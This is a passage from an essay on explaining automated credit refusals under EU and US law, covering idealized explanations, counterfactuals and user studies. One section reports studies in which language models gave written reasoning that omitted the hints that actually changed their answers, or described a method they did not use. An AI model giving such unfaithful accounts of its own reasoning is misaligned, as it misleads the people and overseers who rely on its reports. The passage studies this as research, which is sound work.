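- measures for human oversight, maintenance, and how to store and read its logs.

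An auditor could take much of her file from these instructions. But she wouldn't learn from them why the lender refuses anyone above a 10% risk, or how often its loan officers overrule the formula, because the provider may not know these facts about the lender. Because of the words "where applicable", it also seems that a system with no way of explaining its outputs could still comply, as long as deployers can interpret those outputs well enough to use them properly.

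Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its outputs, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. In effect, the law requires appropriate reliance, which the experiments with recruiters and consultants suggest is hard to achieve.

### A customer who asked for the logic

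An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the firm sent her showed very good credit, and the firm told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to know the significance and likely consequences of the processing. When CK tried to enforce this right, a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to tell her. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said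 the firm should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave a different answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and its result. Even if its system is complex, the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The description must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

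The judgment covers what counts as a sufficient explanation, so it doesn't prevent a firm from also sending a formula for applicants who want to try out different figures.

According to the CJEU, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can hide a mistake in someone's record. EU law addresses this in another part of Article 15, which lets people see and check their data. An applicant may therefore need both the explanation and her data to tell what went wrong.

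The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are convincing but false. Peters imagines software that reports that a system used age when it really used ethnicity. That explanation would fail this standard no matter how well it predicted the system's outputs. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it described to her, the company has to explain the difference.

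Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The CJEU rejected that rule. A firm that claims secrecy must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person gets. This is a sensible way to serve both audiences, since an expert can examine the formula in confidence while CK gets an account she can follow. But she has to rely on the authority to check whether that account is true.

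The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A scoring firm can therefore owe an explanation for a phone company's refusal. People have to ask for an explanation under Article 15, but Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR (unrelated to Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act) require organisations to provide information about the logic of such decisions without being asked. A lender should therefore explain its rule to people when they apply, which also gives them more time to plan.

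### Article 86 and the delayed timetable

If a loan officer makes the final decision and treats the model's score as one of several factors, the GDPR right may not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The officer would still have to explain what part the score played, even if she says she made up her own mind.

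The right in Article 86 applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can't use the article if other EU law already gives her the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, infers that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives her no explanation.

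It is harder to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments came into force six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 13 and 14 are in section 2, so neither applies yet.

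Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't on that list. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act's general provisions took effect according to the timeline in FEDIL's *AI Act update*. One problem with this reading is that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and an applicant could reply that the list in Annex III already exists.

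The other, more serious problem is a transitional rule that limits how the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). In its original form, the Act applied to those systems only if someone significantly changed their design after that date. If that condition has not changed, the right may have taken effect but cover almost none of the systems lenders use today.

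Until a court settles this, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86. The GDPR is safer for her to rely on if no person took a real part in the decision. Her rights under the GDPR also don't depend on whether the lender's software counts as AI, whereas the AI Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. One could dispute whether a fixed formula with three inputs does that.

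### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, American lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, even if the applicant doesn't ask. If they refuse, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender therefore can't lawfully give "you did not meet our lending criteria" as its only reason.

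The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the rule. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

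The American rule is strict about whether a lender's reasons are true, but not about whether anyone can understand them. A lender that scored people on the fruit they eat for breakfast would have to say so, but would not have to explain further. EU law requires the account to be both true and intelligible.

A lender that uses a scoring system can choose its reasons in several ways. The CFPB describes two. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, and the other compares it with the average for those who only just passed. Both are feature attributions, but they use different reference points and so can disagree. In the loan example, suppose the average applicant matches the earlier reference applicant, while those who only just get approved have, on average, debts at 40% of their income, half a missed payment and four years of credit history. The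 gaps, in log-odds, would be as follows.

| Factor | Gap from all applicants | Gap from those just approved |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Debt as % of income | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Years of credit history | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Missed payments rank first under both methods, but debt and credit history swap second and third place. If the lender named only two reasons, the choice of method would determine whether the applicant was told about her debts, which she can reduce, or her short credit history, which only time can lengthen. The lender should name all three, because her debts and short history together were enough for a refusal and it is hard to see how either could be a minor reason.

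The CFPB issued two circulars relevant to lenders' use of AI, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that it withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The first, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that use AI and pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist even when none of them fits.

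Lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute and the regulation require it, and using a more complicated model doesn't exempt them. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and don't "impose any legal requirements on external parties". The regulator may now be less eager to enforce the requirement against AI lenders, though the withdrawal alone doesn't prove that.

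*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) claims that the regulator issued a new circular, 2026-03, in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services to lenders, and the circular he describes closely resembles the withdrawn one, 2022-03. A lender should find the circular itself before relying on the claim.

A more certain change affects what applicants can do with the reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. They remove all references to disparate impact, the theory that a rule can discriminate by harming one group more than others, even if it never mentions that group. The firm doesn't list refusal notices among the changes. An applicant can therefore still learn which factors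 counted against her, but she may find it harder to argue that those factors discriminate against people like her. The firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the regulator's view.

### What the rules are for

In *Binary Governance* (2019), the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski distinguishes three kinds of reason for regulating algorithmic decisions. Instrumental reasons are to prevent problems such as error and bias. Justificatory reasons are to ensure that decisions rest on legitimate grounds and that someone can show this. Dignitary reasons are to treat people as individuals, not as objects to be sorted. Dignitary reasons are closest to the argument from respect, and justificatory reasons are closest to Lazar's argument about legitimacy.

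| Rule | Its purpose | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Proper use of outputs and fewer risks to health, safety and rights | Instrumental |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Letting people check that processing is lawful, express their view and contest the decision | Instrumental and justificatory, perhaps dignitary |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Giving people a basis for exercising their rights | Instrumental and justificatory |
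| US credit-refusal rule | Exposing discrimination and giving applicants reasons that help them | Mostly instrumental |

The rules for overseers fit the simple pairing of experts with instrumental value, but the rules for decision subjects don't fit the pairing of laypeople with intrinsic value. The CJEU said that the "main purpose" of the right to an explanation is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which treats the explanation as a means. BEUC, the European consumer lobby that campaigned for Article 86, likewise wants explanations that let consumers challenge decisions (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

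The word "main" leaves room for other purposes, and the right to express a view is hard to explain by outcomes alone. Letting an applicant speak may reveal a mistake, but it also treats her as someone whose view counts. If that is part of the right's purpose, an explanation has some constitutive value in EU law, because she can't comment sensibly on a decision without knowing its grounds.

In a 2023 case about medical records, the Court held that a patient didn't have to give reasons for requesting a copy of his data. Under the same approach, the woman whose loan refusal nobody can change could get an explanation without showing that it was any use to her. If the right to an explanation existed only for people who could contest a decision, a lender might ask her why she wanted one.

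Giving everybody a right to an explanation doesn't show that lawmakers thought explanations valuable for their own sake. If people had to prove they needed an explanation, lenders could turn away many who really needed one, so a right for everybody may simply better protect those with practical reasons for wanting one.

### The two notices under each rule

The invented lender refuses people by formula with no loan officer involved, so in the EU the GDPR would apply. Both notices list the data the lender used. Notice A describes the logic only through the changes that would lead to approval, which concern her debts and the passing of time. The CJEU's remark about counterfactuals might be enough to make this lawful. But Notice A doesn't tell her that her missed payments alone were enough for a refusal, and a court could reasonably find that she doesn't understand the reasons. Notice B tells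 her this in line 3, so it is much safer legally.

Neither notice covers the consequences of the processing. The lender should also say whether it will keep the score, pass it to a credit agency, or use it if she applies again.

Line 5, which is the same in both notices, is a bigger problem. Under it, the applicant gets a new decision by a loan officer only if a fact is wrong and she sends proof by 30 November. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, when a lender automates a decision because a contract requires it or the customer consented, the customer can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision without first finding a factual mistake. Notice B lets the applicant express her view by calling Anna Reid, but the lender doesn't promise that Reid will reconsider the refusal.

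In the United States, Notice A would probably fail because it lists three facts about the applicant but doesn't give them as the reasons the lender refused her. The lender could fix this by writing, "We refused you because of your missed payments, the size of your debts and your short credit history." Notice B already gives specific reasons and also explains why they count, which the rule doesn't require. Both would still need the standard notice about discrimination and the name of the agency that supplied her credit record.

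The letter to the woman who has lost her flat also needs to change, because it includes the sentence "We can't change the decision". The thought experiment stipulated that this was true, but a European lender that refuses people automatically would need to have someone who can change it. The sale of the flat may make a new decision pointless to her, but the lender shouldn't decide that for her. Reid could write instead: "I know that the flat has now been sold. If you would still like someone to look at your application again, I will arrange it."

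## Simplifying an explanation without misleading

The CJEU calls for an explanation that is concise and true to the procedure the firm actually applied. Doing both is hard with a complex system, because a short account has to leave things out and the reader can't tell what is missing. Some philosophers think making experts explain themselves to the public can do serious harm.

### Experts who have to justify themselves to the public

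Onora O'Neill argued in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. People who know the public will read what they write may be less honest, as when employers write bland references that reveal nothing.

On O'Neill's account, experts go on acting as before and invent reasons for the record. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the damage can go further and change what experts do. His argument has four steps:

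1. Public transparency demands that experts justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't grasp many of the reasons that experts actually act on.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts do and say.

Some expert reasoning, such as the reasoning behind a climate model, takes training to assess even when it is all written down. Other reasoning is hard to write down at all. For example, a skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby needs help from the combination of its skin tone, movement and eye contact. Beginners work from explicit rules, so requiring experts to use only reasons they can spell out makes them think like beginners.

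Nguyen illustrates several degrees of distortion with a case in which members of the US Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of misusing money because the plays it funded did badly at the box office. An official there could fund the best play and make up a commercial reason (deception). She could choose the best play among those likely to sell a decent number of tickets (limitation). Or she could start choosing plays because they will sell (guidance), in which case her knowledge of theatre would no longer have much influence on her choices. Closer checking can make the distortion worse, because ticket sales are recorded and she can't invent them.

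Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, which also exposes corruption and bias. He thinks people have to weigh what they lose with transparency against what they lose without it in each case.

Only part of this applies to AI. A doctor may change her practice because she has to explain it, but software that describes a finished model from the outside doesn't change the model's outputs. Something like O'Neill's worry remains, because the software can cite factors that didn't affect the model's output, even if nobody means to deceive.

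The pressure to change falls on the people who build and choose the model. A lender that couldn't explain an opaque model's refusals might reject the model, even if it would approve 20 more applicants (limitation). It might also choose inputs because they sound sensible in a letter (guidance). Ahn and Alikhani found that many people favour explanations that mention what they already think is important. A lender that wanted few complaints might therefore use missed loan payments and ignore rent records, even if rent records predicted default better.

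These drawbacks are real, but they don't justify telling a refused applicant nothing. Nguyen is writing about a public that judges experts by standards it can apply itself. An applicant can learn why the lender refused her without having to judge whether the formula is sound, because an auditor can do that. Nguyen would rightly reply that the public then has to trust the auditor, but the lender no longer has to pick a model that every applicant could evaluate.

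He also thinks transparency is easier to justify for COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, because the stakes are high and the people who build such tools know about machine learning but have no particular expertise in fairness. Similarly, a lender may know better than anyone how missed payments relate to default, but it has no special insight into whether an old missed payment should still count against someone.

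### Falsehoods that help people understand

An explanation of a complex model is usually incomplete and false in places. The method LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. The equation works very differently from the neural network it describes, and sometimes it predicts a different output. Critics conclude that such methods produce rationalisations rather than explanations.

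Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that the same objection would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. Their interactions make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, and someone who learns the law understands gases better than before. Such falsehoods are called idealizations.

Some idealizations depart much further from reality. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. Biologists explain this with a model in which sharing benefits a bat because other bats return the favour. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the benefit of returning favours easy to see.

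Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. LIME's equation is simple enough for a person to follow. A zero for a factor's influence means that the factor made no important difference. The equation also leaves out some real influences so that people can see the ones they care about. An applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the refusal, and she couldn't learn that from the activity of each unit in the network. *Idealization and Explainable AI* adds that the right idealization depends on the audience.

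This defence shows only that such methods aren't hopeless in principle. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as the most important in the same decision, and they can't both be right.

Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with him in principle but find a weakness in the comparison. Physicists know what the gas law leaves out because they chose to leave it out. With a neural network, nobody independently understands how the input becomes the output, so nobody can say when an omitted feature might start to matter. Engineers can partly make up for this by running the network as often as they like to find cases where the simple equation goes wrong, though they still can't list everything it omits.

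### Telling an idealization from a deception

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) tries to identify when a falsehood in an explanation is acceptable. The London Underground map shows the tunnels as straighter than they are, which helps passengers. A Dutch institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

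Sullivan's framework comes down to four conditions:

- **Purpose:** the explanation has an appropriate aim for its setting, such as understanding a decision or getting a different one.
- **Practice:** the way of simplifying suits that aim, and someone can justify it.
- **Rules:** the explanation passes a test that shows it has kept what matters.
- **Presentation:** the people who receive it know what it is for and that it has limits.

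There are several possible tests of whether a simplified explanation misleads. One requires the simplified model to give the same output as the original for every input. In a 2019 comparison, even the best method reached just under 85% agreement. Perfect agreement wouldn't be enough either, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Another test, elimination, removes everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied it to these methods. A weaker version would accept an explanation that is probably right, which may suit an engineer looking for bugs, but an applicant who was refused wants the actual reason.

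### What the lender can leave out

The lender's formula is simple enough to apply these tests by hand. The lender could first remove the logarithms. An applicant's total would then be their debts as a percentage of income, plus 15 for each missed payment, minus 2.5 for each year of credit history. The lender approves the loan if the total is 37.5 or less. The refused applicant's total is 45 + 30 − 2.5 = 72.5.

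For anyone whose debts are a whole percentage of income, this rule gives the same decision as the formula, so it passes the first test, and it is far easier to use. It leaves out the probability of default, which an applicant doesn't need when planning her next application but does need if she wants to know what the lender thought of her. A score of 72.5 against a limit of 37.5 sounds damning, even though the lender expected her to repay.

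The elimination test shows which reasons the lender can honestly give. Each row keeps the facts named in the first column and replaces the others with those of the reference applicant, who has debts at 30% of income, no missed payments and five years of history.

| Reason given | Chance of default with only these facts | Decision | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 14.2% | Refused | Yes |
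| Debts and short history | 11.9% | Refused | Yes |
| Debts alone | 8.3% | Approved | No |
| Short history alone | 6.9% | Approved | No |

The first row holds as long as typical debts are above about 20% of income, so it doesn't depend much on the choice of reference.

But a letter that named only the missed payments would pass this test and still mislead her, as the feature attribution would, into thinking that the lender refused her the loan only because of them. The test checks whether the stated reason was enough for a refusal, not what she will infer from it. This is why the lender has to give both sets of reasons and why Sullivan's condition about presentation is separate from the one about rules.

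A simplification can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another, as with a straight-line approximation of the kind LIME uses. Close to the applicant's actual figures, each percentage point of debt adds about 0.86 percentage points to her chance of default, and each missed payment adds about 13. This is accurate enough to explain what counted against her. But if she used it to work out how far to cut her debts, she would aim for about 20% of her income. Her real chance of default would then be 14%, and the lender would refuse her again. She has to get down to 10%, because each further cut helps less than the one before, which a straight line can't show.

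Rounding is usually harmless. A lender can write "3 in 10" for a 31% risk without misleading the applicant. But if the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%, it should give an applicant at 10.4% the decimal, because rounding her risk to "1 in 10" would hide the reason she was refused.

### Choosing which counterfactual to name

Sullivan points out that choosing a few counterfactuals from a large set is still a way of idealizing, because it implies that those few are the ones that matter. The risk is less obvious with counterfactuals because the lender gets them by running the real formula, and every one of them is true.

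The refused applicant could cut her debts to 10% of her income now, or cut them by less and wait a few years. Suppose the lender sells debt advice and mentions only the first option. Everything in the letter is true, but she may sell her car to qualify quickly when she could have taken longer. Naming one option steers her if the options differ in how much they demand of her or earn the lender, and she can't tell that others exist. The lender can avoid most of this by naming different kinds of options and explaining how it chose them.

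Advice can also go wrong by treating her circumstances as if they changed one at a time. Imagine that she can cut her debts by 5 percentage points a year. If she aims for the 10% she needs today, it will take her seven years. But her credit history gets longer while she pays. After five years, her debts will be 20% of her income, and with six years of history she only needs 22.5%. The simple advice would have cost her two years. (Both figures assume that she misses no more payments and that the lender keeps its rule, which it has only promised to do for three years.)

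Sullivan treats this as the difference between a question about the model and a question about the world. A lender only has to describe how its formula treats the inputs to explain a decision, but to advise an applicant it also has to know how those inputs affect one another in her life. Most methods for generating recourse don't account for these effects.

The two aims can conflict more sharply, as when the main reason for a refusal was the applicant's race. A list of things the applicant could change wouldn't include race, so useful advice would hide the discrimination. Sullivan therefore accepts advice that omits the main reasons only if the reader knows it doesn't explain the decision. She and Philippe Verreault-Julien have suggested that lenders call such advice a recommendation.

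### A false story that helps

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges an explanation by how much it could improve on the decisions people make without it. It applies this measure to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the second, people classified the sentiment of texts, and the explanations contained little that could improve on their unaided decisions. The measure would have predicted, before the second experiment was run, that explanations wouldn't help.

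Judging an explanation by whether people can use it is sensible, but as the only standard it would allow a false explanation. Suppose a lender tells everyone it refuses that they narrowly missed the cutoff. This encourages more of them to pay down their debts, and more are approved the next year. If an explanation is valuable only as a means, and these benefits outweigh the harm to applicants who were never close, the lender has done well. But if the lender owes applicants an explanation for its own sake, it has failed to give them one, because they still don't know why it refused them.

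A false explanation is useful less often than it may seem. A loan applicant can't contest a decision using reasons the lender invented, and a lender that invents reasons will eventually be caught. A false explanation is most likely to be useful when the applicant only needs encouragement or comfort.

The instrumental standard can also be the stricter one. The straight-line approximation is accurate enough to tell her what counted against her, but not accurate enough to plan with. Someone who will never borrow again doesn't need to know the exact point at which the lender would have approved her. The lender can be vague about that without wronging her, but it must still be clear about whether the missed payments mattered.

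*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the resulting practical problem, using fake-review detection as its example. Explanations that faithfully report a model's internals can seem arbitrary to users, while explanations that follow human habits seem clear and persuasive but may have little to do with what the model did. Neither kind gives the applicant real reasons they can follow, which the argument from respect requires.

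### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models make persuasive explanations very easy to produce. If someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way that it generated the answer. The explanation may be right, but the chatbot can write it without access to a record of its own workings.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

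In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, using multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so readers can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

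Planted hints are an artificial test, and both models are now well over a year old, so these percentages may not hold for current models. Even so, a lender that uses a language model to assess applications can't conclude that an applicant's name or postcode had no influence just because the model's written reasoning never mentions them.

People can find such accounts convincing. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then showed them what an AI system had inferred about their values and how it explained those inferences. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, although the system's predictions of their answers to a values questionnaire matched their own answers only moderately. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on the explanations. They studied how people perceived the system, not whether its explanations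 were faithful, so the result shows only how easily a plausible account of themselves can convince people.

Explanations can mislead even when they are well intended. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust explanations too much, which leaves them vulnerable even to explanations that follow best practice. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, human biases and an organisation's priorities as well as to malice. A lender that optimises its software to reduce complaints could end up sending misleading letters without anyone there intending to.

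The lender's checks should depend on the language model's job. If a formula makes the decision and the language model only writes the letter, staff can check every sentence against the formula. If the language model makes the decision, its stated reasons are a hypothesis for the lender to test. If the stated reason is an applicant's debts, the lender can run the elimination test on that claim, repeating it many times because the output may vary. If the model mostly approves her, her debts weren't enough to cause the rejection. The lender should also change only her name and see whether the decisions shift.

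### Layers, stated limits and questions

No single letter suits every reader, so the lender might give people a short explanation and a way to get more. Sullivan mentions combining several imperfect explanations so that each covers what the others miss, but also cites evidence that giving people several at once can confuse them. Giving them one at a time is an obvious compromise.

| Format | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
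|---|---|---|
| Layers | Lets people stop when they know enough | The first layer may give a wrong impression that only a later one corrects |
| Stated limits | Shows what an explanation is for and what it omits | People may ignore a general warning |
| Questions and answers | Lets people pursue what they care about | People can't ask about a problem they don't suspect |

A good test of a layered explanation is whether the first layer would leave a reader believing anything that the second would correct. "We refused you because of your missed payments" fails, because her debts and short history were also enough to refuse her. The first layer should contain both sets of reasons, the facts the lender used, and the deadline for correcting those facts. It should also include the statement that she would probably have repaid, since many people will otherwise assume the opposite. The points rule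 and a few ways to get approved can come next. The formula, its error rates and the origin of the data can go last, for those who want them.

Stated limits should be specific and sit next to whatever they qualify:

> Here are two ways to get approved next time. You can try others on our website. This is advice about your next application. Our reasons for refusing this one are at the top of the letter.

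A note like this can stop someone from mistaking advice for a reason. It can't rescue an explanation that is misleading in itself.

Fleisher's defence says that a good idealization keeps the pattern the audience cares about, but the lender has to guess what that is unless the applicant can ask questions that show it. With a calculator that applies the points rule, she could choose which options to try instead of having the lender choose for her. Anna Reid can answer the questions that aren't about numbers. But the lender has to list the missed payments without being asked, because if they belong to someone else with the same name, the applicant won't think to ask about them.

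A chatbot could answer many of these questions at any hour, provided it looks up the answers and doesn't improvise them. If the applicant asks whether she would have got the loan with no missed payments, it can run the formula and tell her she wouldn't. If she asks why missed payments count for so much, it should give the lender's published reason. If she asks whether her name made a difference, it should give the result of the auditor's test, or say that nobody has done one and put her through to Reid.

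## Testing whether an explanation serves its purpose

A lender can write its letter carefully and still not know whether it works, because people who write explanations are poor judges of what others will get from them. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to explain a medical AI system to its users under a policy that required clear and accessible explanations. The researchers judged 88% of the explanations likely to be inscrutable to anyone without expertise in machine learning. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix" where a doctor would say "sensitivity". Some developers tried plain language, but used it to describe surrogate models, which patients have little reason to care about. Because the 88% figure is also an expert judgement, finding out what patients can follow requires testing the explanations on patients.

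### Matching the measure to the value

If an explanation is a means to something, the obvious test is whether people who get it achieve that thing.

| Purpose | What the reader does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a mistake | Compares the letter with papers that contradict it on one point | She names the wrong fact and reports no mistakes that aren't there |
| Recourse | Chooses between several changes | The formula would approve her after the change she chose |
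| Contesting a decision | Writes to the lender | Someone who hasn't seen her letter from the lender judges her complaint sound |
| Knowing the truth | Says in her own words why the lender refused her | Her account matches reasons that passed the elimination test |
| Respect | Says whether she felt respected, and why | No score is enough |

The last two rows cover the woman whose loan refusal nobody can change. She can't use an explanation to achieve anything, so no outcome can show that it worked. The lender can check that its reasons are true, that she understood them, and that somebody answers when she calls. It can also ask whether she felt respected, but her feeling isn't proof, because a warm letter full of invented reasons might make her feel respected, and an honest statement that nobody considered her application individually might make her feel disrespected.

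### How empty explanations satisfy people

Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation is much easier than testing what they can do with it. The 1978 photocopier experiment suggested why relying on their satisfaction is risky. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 93% of people agreed to the request after hearing the empty reason, compared with 94% after a real reason and 60% after none.

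Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. "Placebic" explanations have the form of a reason but no content. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten were told that the app used her details to work out her calorie needs, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

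Participants rated their trust in the algorithm on a five-point scale. The median was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

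These groups are very small, and everyone in them had a background in IT. If empty explanations made no difference to the choice of lunch, a gap as large as four to zero would still occur about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a claim that following the recommendation would give people the best result. The four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this claim rather than being reassured by the word "because".

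By contrast, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. Perhaps people can see for themselves when an explanation of a picture is bad, but don't notice when a sentence about an algorithm is too vague. If so, a bad explanation in a refusal letter is more likely to go unnoticed, because the letter describes things the applicant can't see.

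Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) later used much larger samples in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. They ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and concluded that explanations in any form increased trust. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort a government makes to explain itself, whatever the explanation is like. Effort can be a real sign of respect, but an organisation that knows people respond to it can make a show of effort without telling them anything, and a survey about trust wouldn't detect this.

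### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate what they have learned from explanations that do have content. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain how they worked. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people who can name the parts of a thing easily mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Feature attributions seem likely to produce the illusion because they list the parts of a decision.

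Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model. Participants played private lenders, and a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with SHAP attributions in red for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for facts that lowered it. They could call up more requests or invent a borrower and see the prediction. Forty people did this with a moderator watching over video, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

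| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's output for new borrowers. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A researcher who had stopped after the second rating would have reported that explanations improved understanding, but by the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

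Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so we can't tell from the study how much people learned from them. The task was also very hard, because the model combined a hundred decision trees and participants had to predict its behaviour in general, whereas a refused applicant only has to understand one decision. The study is better evidence about ratings, which were too high when people gave them straight after reading.

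Asking people to write down what they have understood seems to correct this, but only if they make an effort. After writing for about 11 minutes, 48% of the moderated participants lowered their rating, compared with 25% of the online participants, who wrote for less than seven minutes.

Explanations in ordinary language can have the same problem as coloured tables. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested such explanations from systems that answer questions about images. The researchers manipulated some of the inputs to see whether people could use the explanations to diagnose a system's limitations. Participants had difficulty judging accurately what the system could do, even in this simple case.

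### Novices alone and in groups

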